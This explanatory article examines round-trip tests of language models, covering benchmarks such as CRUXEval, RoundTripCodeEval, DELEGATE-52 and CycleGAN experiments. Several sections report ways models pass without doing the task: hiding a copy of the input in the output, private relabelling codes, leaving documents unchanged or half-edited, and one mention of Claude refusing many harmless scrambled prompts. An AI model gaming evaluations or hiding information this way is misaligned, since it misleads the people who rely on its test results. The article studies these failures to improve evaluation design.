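# Round-trip tests of language models: whether a model can undo what it has done

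## What is a round-trip test, and how does it differ from testing one direction?

A round-trip test checks a language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to text) by having it transform something and then transform it back. An examiner might ask the model to compress a string of characters and then restore it, or to describe a piece of software in English and then write the software again from the description. The model passes if the result matches the original. Researchers have run such tests on computer code, questions and answers, molecules and office documents. One advantage is that the examiner already has the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for the intermediate step.

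The transformation on the way out is the forward step, and the one that should recover the original is the inverse step. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, set out the condition for compression. An encoder, enc, turns a string x into a compressed form z. A decoder, dec, turns z back into a string. The pair loses nothing if

dec(enc(x)) = x, for every string x.

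A round-trip test uses a language model for one or both of two functions, and checks on particular strings whether the second function recovers the original input from the first function's output. A comparison rule decides whether the recovered input counts as the same as the original. For compression, the natural rule is exact match, where one wrong character means failure. For software, examiners often accept behavioural equivalence, meaning the new program may look different as long as it gives the same results on a set of tests.

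### A worked example

Run-length encoding, one of the simplest compression methods, replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and the length of the run. To encode "aaabbbcc", the encoder reads from the left and keeps track of the current character and its count. When it reaches the first b, the count is 3, so it writes "a3" and restarts the count at 1. It writes "b3" at the first c and "c2" at the end of the string. The result is "a3b3c2", which has six characters instead of eight.

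Decoding is simpler. The decoder reads each letter and its number, then prints the letter that many times, giving aaa, then bbb, then cc. Together these form the original "aaabbbcc", so the condition holds for this string.

### Three designs

Papers in this area often conflate three ways of testing a model on such a task. The three tests differ in what input the model receives and what counts as a correct answer.

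| Design | What the model receives | What the examiner scores |
|---|---|---|
| One-direction test | "aaabbbcc", with a request to encode it | Whether the reply is "a3b3c2" |
| Paired-direction test | "aaabbbcc" to encode and, as a separate question, the correct code "a3b3c2" to decode | Each reply separately |
| Composed round trip | "aaabbbcc" to encode, then the model's own reply to decode | Whether the final string is "aaabbbcc" |

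Suppose a model is asked to encode "aaabbbcc" but drops a b and writes "a3b2c2" instead of "a3b3c2". A one-direction test records the error and ends. In a paired-direction test, the examiner records the same error, then supplies the correct "a3b3c2", which the model may well decode correctly to earn the second mark. In a composed round trip, the examiner gives the model its own "a3b2c2" to decode. If the model decodes it correctly, it writes "aaabbcc" and still fails, and the final score alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

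*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a clear example of a test that pairs the two directions. It has 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the output it produces. In one task, the model sees the function and the input and predicts the output. In the other, it sees the function and the output and has to find an input that would produce it. One of the functions strips any a's from the end of a string, then any e's. Given "xxxxaaee", it finds no a's at the end, removes the two e's, and returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 incorrectly predicted "xxxx", but when asked for an input that yields "xxxxaa", it correctly answered "xxxxaae". This differs from the benchmark's own input, but the benchmark accepts any input that produces the given output.

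Splits like that occur on individual items. But over the whole benchmark, GPT-4 scored 81% on outputs and 75% on inputs when prompted to reason step by step, and Gu and colleagues found that the two scores were strongly correlated across models.

The examiner also has to choose which program to show the model. A model shown the decoder can turn "a3b3c2" into "aaabbbcc" by following the program's instructions, but a model shown only the encoder must first work out how to reverse it. Maveli and colleagues' benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, pairs each direction with each program, which makes four tasks for every string. Each task starts from a correct value and is scored separately, so these are paired-direction tests despite the benchmark's name.

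The main reason to prefer the composed version, even though it muddles the two steps, is that it doesn't need a correct intermediate result, as the paired version does. A reference program, meaning a trusted program that performs the step correctly, can supply "a3b3c2", but there is no single correct English description of a page of code. The composed version does have to keep the original out of the model's view during the inverse step, since the model could simply copy it. The document-editing experiments in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) give the model an edit and the instruction that undoes it in separate sessions, for this or a very similar reason.

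### Why one direction can mislead

A correct output is weak evidence of how the model produced it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorization, which it defines as reproducing a previously seen sequence almost word for word. It notes that many reasoning benchmarks contain items a model can answer by recall.

The clearest demonstration uses shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. There are 25 of them, and anyone who can undo one can undo them all. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in each cipher, giving it the shift and an example every time. It got 82% right for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and at least half for a shift of 13, but under 3% for every other shift. Those three shifts are the most common on the web. Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums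 use 13 to hide spoilers. An examiner who tested only a shift of 3 would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had a general procedure for decoding shift ciphers.

The effect is smaller in newer models than in GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better on rare variants of common tasks, but its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for improbable hidden sentences to 92% for probable ones. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling each word backwards, and told the models how to unscramble them. The leading commercial models mostly handled these well, except that Claude refused many of the scrambled prompts. Open-weight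 models lost up to 54% of accuracy on average.

Familiar content can mislead in the same way as familiar procedures. In *MemoReason* (2026), nine models answered reasoning questions about documents in which fictitious entities replaced real ones. All nine did significantly worse when the substitution changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. One would expect this pattern if the models relied partly on what they remembered about the real entities.

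Memorization doesn't explain every good score, though. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) tested eight code models for a memorization advantage across 19 datasets and found much less of one than people had assumed on two widely used datasets, CVE-Fixes and Defects4J.

A one-direction score can also mislead if the examiner picked easy inputs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) had recent models predict what programs would print, without running them. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning turned up, scored 93.0% on inputs that made for short runs, but 77.0% on inputs that made the same programs run longer. (The longer inputs also changed the values and the paths through the code, so length alone may not explain the drop.) This test exposed the errors while working in only one direction. Another remedy is to change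 the inputs and expected outputs so that a remembered answer no longer fits, as *RepoReasoner* (2026) does. Running the task backwards is one option among several, and choosing it needs a separate justification.

### The hypothesis that an inverse is harder to fake

Maveli and colleagues argue that a model can often get the forward step right through surface patterns or memory, whereas inversion "cannot be solved by local pattern matching alone" and so requires a consistent internal model of what the code does. This argument has some merit. Training text presumably contains far more worked examples of programs running forwards than of their inputs being reconstructed, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is merely plausible.

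But it is a hypothesis, and the cipher experiments are evidence against it. Decoding is the inverse step in those experiments, and GPT-4 often faked it, though not well. Given "But this time, there may also be another reason" encoded with a shift of 8, it returned "Say what you, think and then be silent", which is roughly English but unrelated to the message. When the original is likely to be an ordinary sentence, a model can draw on what such sentences usually look like as well as on the cipher.

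The alphabet has 26 letters, so encoding and decoding with a shift of 13 are the same operation. GPT-4 nevertheless decoded ordinary sentences with 51% accuracy and encoded them with 21%. On sentences of shuffled, unlikely words, the gap nearly closed, with 13% accuracy for decoding and 11% for encoding. Most of the advantage in decoding, the inverse step, seems to have come from how predictable the answer was.

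Compression is a better place to look for the effect than English, because the originals can be strings that nobody would guess. But "a3b3c2" is almost a set of instructions for its own decoding, and Maveli and colleagues note that decoding lets a model exploit surface regularities in the compressed string. Whether an inverse is harder to fake probably depends on the task and on which direction has the more guessable answer.

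### Two meanings of self-consistency

Papers on round trips often call the property they look for "self-consistency", a term that already had a well-known use. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used it to name a method for improving a model's answers. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in each reply so that its reasoning varies, and the most common final answer is used. With 40 replies per question, the method raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

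For the run-length string, this would mean asking the model to encode "aaabbbcc" forty times and taking the most common answer. If "a3b3c2" came up twenty-five times and "a3b2c2" fifteen, the answer would be "a3b3c2". All forty samples run in the same direction, so no step undoes another. A model that dropped the same b every time would count as perfectly self-consistent. A round trip would catch the error unless the model happened to put the b back when decoding.

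In the round-trip sense, consistency means that what comes back agrees with the input. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) pairs each operation with an inverse and checks that applying both returns roughly the original text or code. This is closer to the broader usage in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023), where a model is self-consistent if no two of its statements contradict each other.

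### Where the idea came from

The idea came to language models from machine translation. Someone who cannot read Finnish can have an English sentence translated into Finnish and back, then compare the two English versions, though researchers dispute how much this reveals about the quality of the translation. Recent work on round trips in chemistry and document editing cites a 2005 paper by Somers for the principle. In 2016 Sennrich, Haddow and Birch used back-translation for a different purpose, machine-translating ordinary text to create extra sentence pairs for training a translation system.

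Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, adapted that idea to question answering. One model picked a possible answer out of a passage, such as "1903" from a text about Boston's baseball team. Another wrote a question to fit it, "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third answered the question from the passage. If it gave the same answer, 1903, the example went into the training data; otherwise it was discarded. Systems trained on the filtered examples did better than systems trained without the check, but the filter still let many errors through. In a sample the team checked by hand, only 39% of the 46 examples that had passed were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed.

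Researchers next applied round trips to code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) describes a tool that turned a user's request about a table into code, the code into plain language, and the plain language back into code. The benchmark counted how often the second program, or its result, equalled the first. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) made the round trip into a general method for scoring code models. They took the idea from property-based testing, in which programmers state a rule that must hold for every input instead of listing the expected outputs one by one. Their example was that compressing and then decompressing data must return the original.

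Since then the method has spread to fields where the two directions are separate skills. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested chemistry models on working out the ingredients for a molecule and on predicting what given ingredients would produce. One model, ChemDFM, recovered its starting point exactly in 3.2% of cases when it worked out the ingredients first, and in 54.7% when it predicted the product first.

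## What does passing or failing a round trip prove?

If the forward step has a valid inverse and the comparison rule is sound, two correct steps always return the original, so a failed round trip proves that the model made at least one error. A pass does not prove that both steps were correct, because a wrong forward step followed by a wrong inverse step can also return the original.

### What a failure shows

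A failed round trip doesn't show which step went wrong. The model that dropped a b while encoding ended up with "aaabbcc", but a model that correctly encoded the string as "a3b3c2" and then dropped a b while decoding would end up with the same result.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* lists as a limitation that it could measure damage to a document only after every second edit, and could not tell how much of the damage each edit caused. Allamanis and colleagues point out a related problem. If a model describes code badly, it then has to write code from a bad description, so the test reveals little about how well it could write code from a good one. This matters to anyone who cares about only one of the two skills.

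### Why a pass does not show that the forward step was right

Let f be the correct forward map and f⁻¹ its inverse. Let π be any permutation of the inputs, meaning a rule that swaps them around so that each input takes the place of exactly one other, or keeps its own. Now imagine a model whose forward step applies π first and then f, written f∘π. Its inverse step applies f⁻¹ first and then π⁻¹, written π⁻¹∘f⁻¹. For every input x,

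π⁻¹(f⁻¹(f(π(x)))) = π⁻¹(π(x)) = x.

A model can pass a round trip on every input and still get the forward step wrong. Suppose the correct forward step is an invertible function f, but the model first shuffles the inputs with a permutation π, so it computes f(π(x)). If its backward step applies f⁻¹ and then π⁻¹, it always recovers x, yet its forward output is wrong for every x that π moves. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 permutations, and a model using any of them would pass, but only the permutation that leaves every input in place makes the forward step correct for all ten.

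In run-length encoding, π might swap a's and b's, so that "aaabbbcc" becomes "b3a3c2" and the decoder swaps the letters back. Or the encoder might add one to every count and the decoder subtract one. The encoder then writes "a4b4c3", and the decoder returns "aaabbbcc". Every encoding is wrong and every round trip passes. (Lengthening each run by one isn't strictly a permutation of all strings, since it never produces a run of length one. The cancellation needs only a decoder that can undo the change.)

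This problem also arises in image translation. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps, for example, and another to turn maps into photographs, without matched pairs to learn from. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, noted that a network trained only to produce realistic maps could assign them to photographs at random. CycleGAN added the round-trip requirement to narrow the possible pairings. But Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, showed that this requirement leaves much of the ambiguity. A network can turn each photograph of a shoe into the outline of a different shoe, and the pair of networks still gets a perfect round-trip score if the second one undoes the swap.

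Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one relabelling. So even a perfect score, on outputs that all look right as a group, determines the forward map only up to a relabelling. They also found that networks do learn such relabellings. When they trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, the natural solution was to leave each digit unchanged, but the network learned to permute them, for example swapping 2s and 6s.

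In their experiment with brain scans, flipping the network's output left to right raised the training error only from 0.83 to 1.01, even though the output's similarity to the true scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels. The flip became easy to detect when they added a comparison from outside the loop, a term that compared each output directly with its input. The same flip then raised the error from 0.46 to 2.31.

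Such methods work even though many wrong solutions score perfectly. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to networks settling on the simplest mapping that fits, whereas Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the network's design matters a great deal. A language model that has only been prompted has some further protection, because it has presumably seen many correct examples of run-length encoding and an ordinary test gives it no reason to develop a private code. The same misunderstanding in both steps seems more likely than an elaborate relabelling, since one model performs both. For instance, a model that started counting at zero would write "a2b2c1" instead of "a3b3c2" and still recover the original string.

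### Passing without doing the task

A model that relabels its inputs still transforms them, but a model could also get a perfect score by returning its input unchanged both times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* checked for this and found that models rarely did it.

A model can also pass by keeping a copy of the input in its output. If asked to sort a ledger by category, it could write the sorted version below the original, and the inverse step would only have to delete the sorted version. Maveli and colleagues make the general point that any function A can be turned into a function B that returns its input along with the answer, B(x) = (x, A(x)). Inverting B is trivial, however hard A is to invert, because the output contains x.

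The same trick works when the forward step is to describe code in English. A model could repeat the code instead of describing it, then copy it back. Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters, mainly to keep wordy models from gaining an advantage. The limit also leaves less room for copying, but doesn't prevent it, since some of the code passages they took from real projects were as short as 32 characters. They thought copying was unlikely in models with ordinary training, but warned that it could arise if developers trained a model to maximise its round-trip score. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* gives a similar warning about models that learn to leave a document alone or to store copies of it.

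A model can also hide a copy of the input in its output. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet the photograph rebuilt from the map had the dots in the same places. The network had stored the missing detail in tiny variations of brightness, which the team made visible by amplifying the contrast. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls the hidden signal a "full-resolution blueprint" of the source image.

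The recovery was fragile. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. An examiner could run a similar test on text by paraphrasing a description before the inverse step. If the paraphrase keeps the meaning but the model can no longer recover the original, the model was probably relying on something other than the meaning.

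Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the task itself. Many photographs, with different roof colours and tree positions, correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild its photograph. The network was still trained to reproduce the original photograph exactly, and it learned to do so by hiding the missing information in the map. This case violates the assumption that a valid inverse exists, but the same trick would also work on a task that has one.

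The problem takes a subtler form in a recent use of round trips, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. One copy of a model turns an activation (the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer) into a few English phrases. Another copy turns the phrases back into numbers, and training rewards a close match. For three Claude models, the rebuilt numbers captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good match shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text may still describe it wrongly, just as "a4b4c3" gives the wrong counts for "aaabbbcc" but still identifies it to a decoder that subtracts one from each count.

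Anthropic's researchers checked their main findings by other means. In one case, the text suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, converted both versions into numbers, and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than the reconstruction, because it depends on what the original model does next. But Šekrst and Geld say that a similar experiment shows that the state affects the model's choice without showing what the state is. A belief, a representation of the instructions and a leaning towards one output would all respond to the steering in the same way.

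### How often should a model with ordinary errors pass?

Most failures probably come from ordinary slips, and one can work out how often these should break a round trip. Let p be the chance that the forward output is correct. Let q be the chance that the model recovers the original from a correct forward output, and r the chance that it recovers the original from a wrong one. A model can pass by either route, so

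pass rate = pq + (1 − p)r.

If p = q = 0.9 and r = 0, the model encodes 90 out of 100 strings correctly and then decodes 81 of those correctly, so the pass rate is 0.81. This is nine points below both one-way scores, even though the two skills don't conflict.

Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass the forward and backward tasks in their compression benchmark but fail the combined round trip. They conclude that the models have "mutually inconsistent internal representations". A lower combined score doesn't establish this, because ordinary errors would also produce one.

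The claim is even harder to defend for a single string. If a model encodes the string correctly, its output is exactly what the examiner would have supplied in a paired-direction test, so the decoding question is the same in both tests. A model that passes both directions separately can fail the round trip only if its replies vary from run to run, the prompts differ, or the marking accepted a slightly wrong encoding.

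The formula also covers the off-by-one model, which has p = 0 and r = 1 and so passes every time. The pass rate is a weighted average of q and r, so if it is higher than q, the model is recovering originals more often from its wrong outputs than from its correct ones. In that case the examiner should suspect a private code or a hidden copy.

Setting r to 0 assumes that errors in the forward step never disappear on the way back. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* makes roughly this assumption, arguing that the inverse step should keep different inputs different and that two errors will rarely cancel. As support, it reports that low-scoring documents had real damage when inspected. But r concerns round trips that score well despite a bad forward step, and inspecting low-scoring documents can't reveal those.

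Even with a perfect decoder, r can be above zero. For example, an encoder that writes "a2a1b3c2" breaks the rule that each run gets a single count, but the decoder still prints "aaabbbcc".

In code, r can be high because the surrounding program makes the missing lines obvious. Allamanis and colleagues measured this by replacing the model's description with an uninformative comment, such as "TODO: Implement.", and counting how often the inverse step still succeeded. They subtracted that rate from the round-trip pass rate and called the difference the forward lift. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, DeepSeekCoder-33B passed 40.2% of round trips with a lift of 30.4 points, so it passed about 10% with only the uninformative comment. PaLM 2-S, a much weaker model, passed 8.3% with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help. The rate without a description is only a rough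 guide to r, since a wrong description may make the inverse step fail where an uninformative one would not.

The value of q applies only to the strings that the model encoded correctly, and these may be the easier ones. If the same strings are hard in both directions, the model will decode that subset better than the full set, and multiplying two published one-way scores will underestimate the round-trip score.

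In a paired-direction test, by contrast, p and q are both shares of the full set of items. The share of items that the model passes in both directions must lie between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

The upper bound holds because a model can't pass both directions on more items than it passes in its weaker one. The lower bound comes from the case where the model fails different items in each direction. The failures then cover (1 − p) + (1 − q) of the items, which leaves p + q − 1 passed in both directions, or zero if that number is negative. A model that passes 90% of items in each direction therefore passes between 80% and 90% in both, and 81% if the errors are independent.

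GPT-4's scores of 81% and 75% on CRUXEval are compatible with anything from 56% to 75% of functions correct in both directions. With scores of 50% and 40%, the range would be 0% to 40%. Averages like these are weak evidence of whether a model can handle both directions of the same item, so an examiner has to compare the results item by item.

### Finding the faulty step by substitution

An examiner who has a reference encoder and decoder can locate the error by substituting them for the model one at a time. The model encodes for the reference decoder in one run, decodes the reference encoder's output in another, and does both steps in a third. The examiner should also run the two reference programs together, since any string they fail to return unchanged points to a fault in the test.

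The numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage of strings that each of five imaginary models would recover.

| Imaginary model | Model encodes, reference decodes | Reference encodes, model decodes | Model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips in both steps | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Weak encoder | 60 | 98 | 59 |
| Weak decoder | 98 | 60 | 59 |
| Adds one, then subtracts one | 0 | 0 | 100 |
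| Conflicting conventions | 90 | 90 | 45 |

The model with a weak encoder and the model with a weak decoder both score 59% on the round trip, and only the mixed runs distinguish them. The off-by-one model looks perfect until its encoder or decoder is paired with a reference program. The reference decoder turns its encoding, "a4b4c3", into "aaaabbbbccc", and its own decoder turns a correct "a3b3c2" into "aabbc".

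Moriakov and colleagues construct the relabelling in their proof in the same way. They apply the forward map of one perfect solution and then the inverse map of another, which gives the relabelling that separates the two. Passing the model's encodings to a reference decoder also does this. If every string comes back unchanged, there is no relabelling. Here, the decoder's output shows that the relabelling lengthens every run by one.

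Only the model with conflicting conventions could fairly be called inconsistent, because its two steps follow different rules. It scores 90% on each step separately, so it should recover at least 80% of strings when it does both, but it recovers 45%. Suppose that out of every 100 strings, it writes the standard code for 50 and splits a run in another 40, as in "a2a1b3c2". The reference decoder recovers all 90 strings. The model recovers 45 of the 50 strings with standard codes and none of those with split runs. Comparing its encodings with the reference encoder's would have revealed the mismatch earlier, because only 50 of the 100 would have matched.

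Substitution is harder when no reference program exists, as with English descriptions of code. A second language model could take over one of the roles, and it would be unlikely to share the first model's private encoding. In CycleGAN, by contrast, the two networks train together, and Chu and colleagues found that the network rebuilding the photographs became easier to steer with hidden signals as training went on.

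But a second model adds errors of its own. Allamanis and colleagues considered mixing models and decided against it. In their example, two models write code equally well but one describes code badly. If the other has to work from those bad descriptions, it will produce poor code, and an examiner could wrongly conclude that it can't program. They used the same model for both steps, which avoids that mistake but combines the two skills in one score.

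## What counts as a valid inverse?

A failed round trip proves that the model made an error only if a perfect model would have passed. Suppose the forward step, f, sends two different inputs to the same output. If the inverse step is given only that output, any answer it returns will be wrong for at least one of the inputs. Recovering every input therefore requires f to be injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs.

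The function has to be injective only on the inputs that the test uses. Take a run-length encoder that writes each character followed by its count, all as plain text. It turns both "12" and a row of 121 ones into "1121", so no decoder can reliably recover both inputs. The encoder still makes a fair test on strings of letters, where this problem never arises. RoundTripCodeEval, the compression benchmark by Maveli and colleagues, has server logs and tables of numbers among its inputs. Its encoder avoids the clash by writing a list of pairs, so that "12" becomes [(1,1),(2,1)] and the row of ones becomes [(1,121)].

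### Left inverses and standard forms

A function g is a left inverse of f if g(f(x)) = x for every input x. The run-length decoder is a left inverse of the encoder, since dec(enc(x)) = x. Decoding first and then encoding doesn't always return the original list. The decoder turns both [(a,3)] and [(a,1),(a,2)] into "aaa", which the encoder turns into [(a,3)].

There are many such codes. A run of n identical letters can be split into shorter runs in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, counting the unsplit run as one of them. The string "aaabbbcc" has runs of 3, 3 and 2, so 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 different lists decode to it, and the encoder would write only one of them. (Allowing counts of zero makes the number infinite, because the benchmark's decoder reads (d,0) as no letters at all.)

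An instruction to invert the decoder has a single answer only if somebody fixes a standard form. For run-length encoding, the standard form requires neighbouring pairs to have different letters and every count to be at least one. Maveli and colleagues describe their compression methods as bijections, meaning that each input matches exactly one code and each code matches exactly one input. This is true of run-length encoding only if non-standard codes are excluded. Their formula is dec(enc(x)) = x, but in words they require that re-encoding a decoded input reproduces the code, which is enc(dec(z)) = z. Both requirements are met if only standard codes are allowed.

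One of the benchmark's four tasks depends on this convention. The model receives "aaabbbcc" and the decoder's program, and must give the code. Any of the 32 lists would make the program print the right string, but the scoring accepts only one. The worked example in each prompt may well convey the convention for run-length encoding, but arithmetic coding and Huffman coding depend more on convention. An examiner who doesn't want to fix a standard form can run the decoder on the model's answer and accept any code that produces the right string.

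### When many inputs give the same output

In Gu and colleagues' CRUXEval, any input that produces the required output counts as correct. This suits functions that aren't injective. For example, the function that strips a's and then e's from the end of a string returns "xxxxaa" for "xxxxaae", "xxxxaaee", "xxxxaaeea" and infinitely many other strings.

If g(y) is the model's answer for the output y, CRUXEval checks that

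f(g(y)) = y,

whereas recovery of the original input would require

g(f(x)) = x.

The check f(g(y)) = y tests whether the model found an input that produces y. The stricter check, g(f(x)) = x, tests whether it recovered the original input x, which is fair to require only if no other input produces the same output. A model that passes the stricter check on x also passes the first on y = f(x), because applying f to both sides of g(f(x)) = x gives f(g(f(x))) = f(x). The converse is guaranteed only when f is injective.

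The two checks differ much more on some items than on others. One function in the benchmark writes each character followed by its lower-case form, so "lalak" becomes "llaallaakk". No other input gives that output, so the two checks have the same correct answer. GPT-4 answered "LAK", which would have produced "LlAaKk". Another function returns "Half Life" for whole numbers from 1 to 999 and "Not found" for all others. A model that needs an input for "Not found" can offer 0 or 5,000, but would match the examiner's 6173 only by luck. A correct answer here is almost no evidence of whether the model can trace code backwards. GPT-4 consistently got this item wrong in the forward direction.

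The benchmark's scores date from early 2024 and are mainly of historical interest. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 67% on predicting inputs and 63% on predicting outputs. Reasoning step by step added 8 points on inputs and 18 on outputs. Gu and colleagues say outputs gained more because predicting an output only requires following the program line by line. GPT-4 may have done better on inputs when it answered directly because it could choose among several valid ones, but the scores alone can't show that.

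Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on 65 input questions and 54 output questions, but only 22 functions were on both lists. So for most of the functions it always failed in one direction, it succeeded at least once in the other.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, was trained on records of Python programs as they ran. Its CRUXEval output score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was nearly unchanged, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

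Inverting a function can still be hard when any input that produces the given output is accepted. Maveli and colleagues give an extreme case based on Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching lists of strings. A function that takes a puzzle with its solution, checks the solution and returns only the puzzle is simple to run forwards. Running it backwards means solving the puzzle, and no program can decide, for every such puzzle, whether a solution exists.

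### Forward steps that lose information

Many useful forward steps lose information. Sorting a list discards its old order, and replacing a probability with a word such as "likely" discards the exact number. Such steps have no left inverse, but the inverse step can still succeed if it receives information besides the forward output.

Bidirectional programming, which keeps two versions of the same data in step, works this way. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bidirectional Tree Transformations*, built such programs from a pair of functions. The function get takes the full source, s, and produces a simpler view of it. The function put takes a view, v, which someone may have edited, together with the old source, and produces an updated source. The pair should obey two laws:

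put(get(s), s) = s

get(put(v, s)) = v

Suppose the source is a list of names and telephone numbers, and the view shows only the names. The law put(get(s), s) = s requires that putting back an unedited view leaves the source unchanged. The law get(put(v, s)) = v requires that edits are kept, so if someone changes "Ana" to "Anna" in the view and puts it back, the next view has to show "Anna". The names don't determine the telephone numbers, but put can copy the numbers from the old source.

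On its own, the law put(get(s), s) = s would make a poor test of a language model, even though it looks like a round trip, because the model could return s without looking at the view. If the view has been changed, returning s violates get(put(v, s)) = v because the change is lost. An examiner who lets the model see the original during the inverse step should therefore edit the view first.

DELEGATE-52, the document-editing benchmark introduced in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, has the model save information that an edit would otherwise lose. If an edit reorders a document's sections, the instruction also requires the model to record the old order in a separate file, original_order.csv. The forward step is then injective, because the reordered document and the file together identify the original. Unlike put, the inverse step receives the edited document and this record,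 but not the old document.

Side files make many more edits reversible, and the benchmark uses them extensively. They also change what the test measures, because the model writes the side file itself, and a mistake there can make the round trip fail even if the reordering was flawless. Some edits are still not reversible, including deleting content and rewriting a text in a freely chosen style.

The benchmark's small set of image edits doesn't appear to have a comparable safeguard. In one edit, the model replaces the chicken in a photograph with salmon and then turns the salmon back into chicken. Even a perfect editor couldn't know what the original chicken looked like. The best image model scored 30% after ten round trips, far below the best text models. The paper concludes that image models do much more damage, though some of that damage was probably unavoidable.

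### An experiment with data models and database schemas

*Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution* (Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti) tests whether an edit survives a round trip between two descriptions of the same data, a class diagram and a database schema. The class diagram lists the kinds of thing a program handles, such as customers and orders, and shows how they relate. The schema defines the tables that store them.

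Converting between a schema and a diagram generally loses information. For example, a diagram can show that one class is a special kind of another, but an ordinary schema can't show this explicitly. The schemas in this experiment, however, included labels such as "superType" and "enum", which seem to have served the same purpose as DELEGATE-52's side file.

The team took ten matched pairs of diagrams and schemas and applied ten kinds of edit to each pair, from renaming a class to splitting one class into two. They edited both the diagram and the schema by hand, so they had a correct answer for the intermediate step as well as the final one. Each model received the edited schema and one worked example, wrote a diagram, and then turned its own diagram back into a schema. Every model completed 100 of these round trips. The table shows how many files opened in standard software and how many contained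 the intended edit.

| Model | Diagram opens | Diagram has the edit | Final schema opens | Final schema has the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 95 | 88 | 77 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 | 75 | 55 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 71 | 55 | 70 | 46 |

The models lost most of the missing edits while writing the diagram. GPT-5, for example, had lost 26 edits after this step and a net 6 more by the end. Without a reference answer for the intermediate step, the round trip couldn't have shown where the edits were lost. Small local edits such as renaming generally survived better than splits and merges, which require consistent changes in several places.

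Dao and colleagues also describe two ways an error in the diagram can affect the final schema. The second step may partly repair the error, which they call "self-healing", or carry it over into a schema that looks valid, which they call "error masking". In one example of error masking, Gemini 2.5 had to split a class called Node into NodeMeta and NodeData. It wrongly made NodeData a kind of NodeMeta, and its final schema kept this false relationship.

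Error masking can mislead someone who checks only that the schema opens, but a round-trip test catches the error by comparing the schema with the one the model started from. Self-healing is a bigger problem for a round-trip test because it removes errors before the final schema is checked. When the edit was to rename a class, Gemini 2.5's diagrams matched 88% of the expected lines on average, and the schemas it rebuilt from them matched almost 100%. When the edit was to split a class, DeepSeek V3's figures were 66% and 88%. The diagram and schema percentages aren't directly comparable, because they count different kinds of lines and some mistakes in a diagram may not affect the schema. Still, an examiner who saw only the final schemas would have overestimated how well the first step went.

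### Conditions on the edits

An edit can have a mathematically valid inverse and still make a bad test. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* lists several other conditions a round trip must meet.

Non-triviality requires the model to change the document in the forward step. An instruction to sort a ledger by date breaks this condition if the ledger is already in date order, because a model that does nothing passes. To check whether models were avoiding the work, the benchmark's designers had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of steps, but only part of it in 17%. That share was still 9.5% among round trips with near-perfect scores. A half-finished edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

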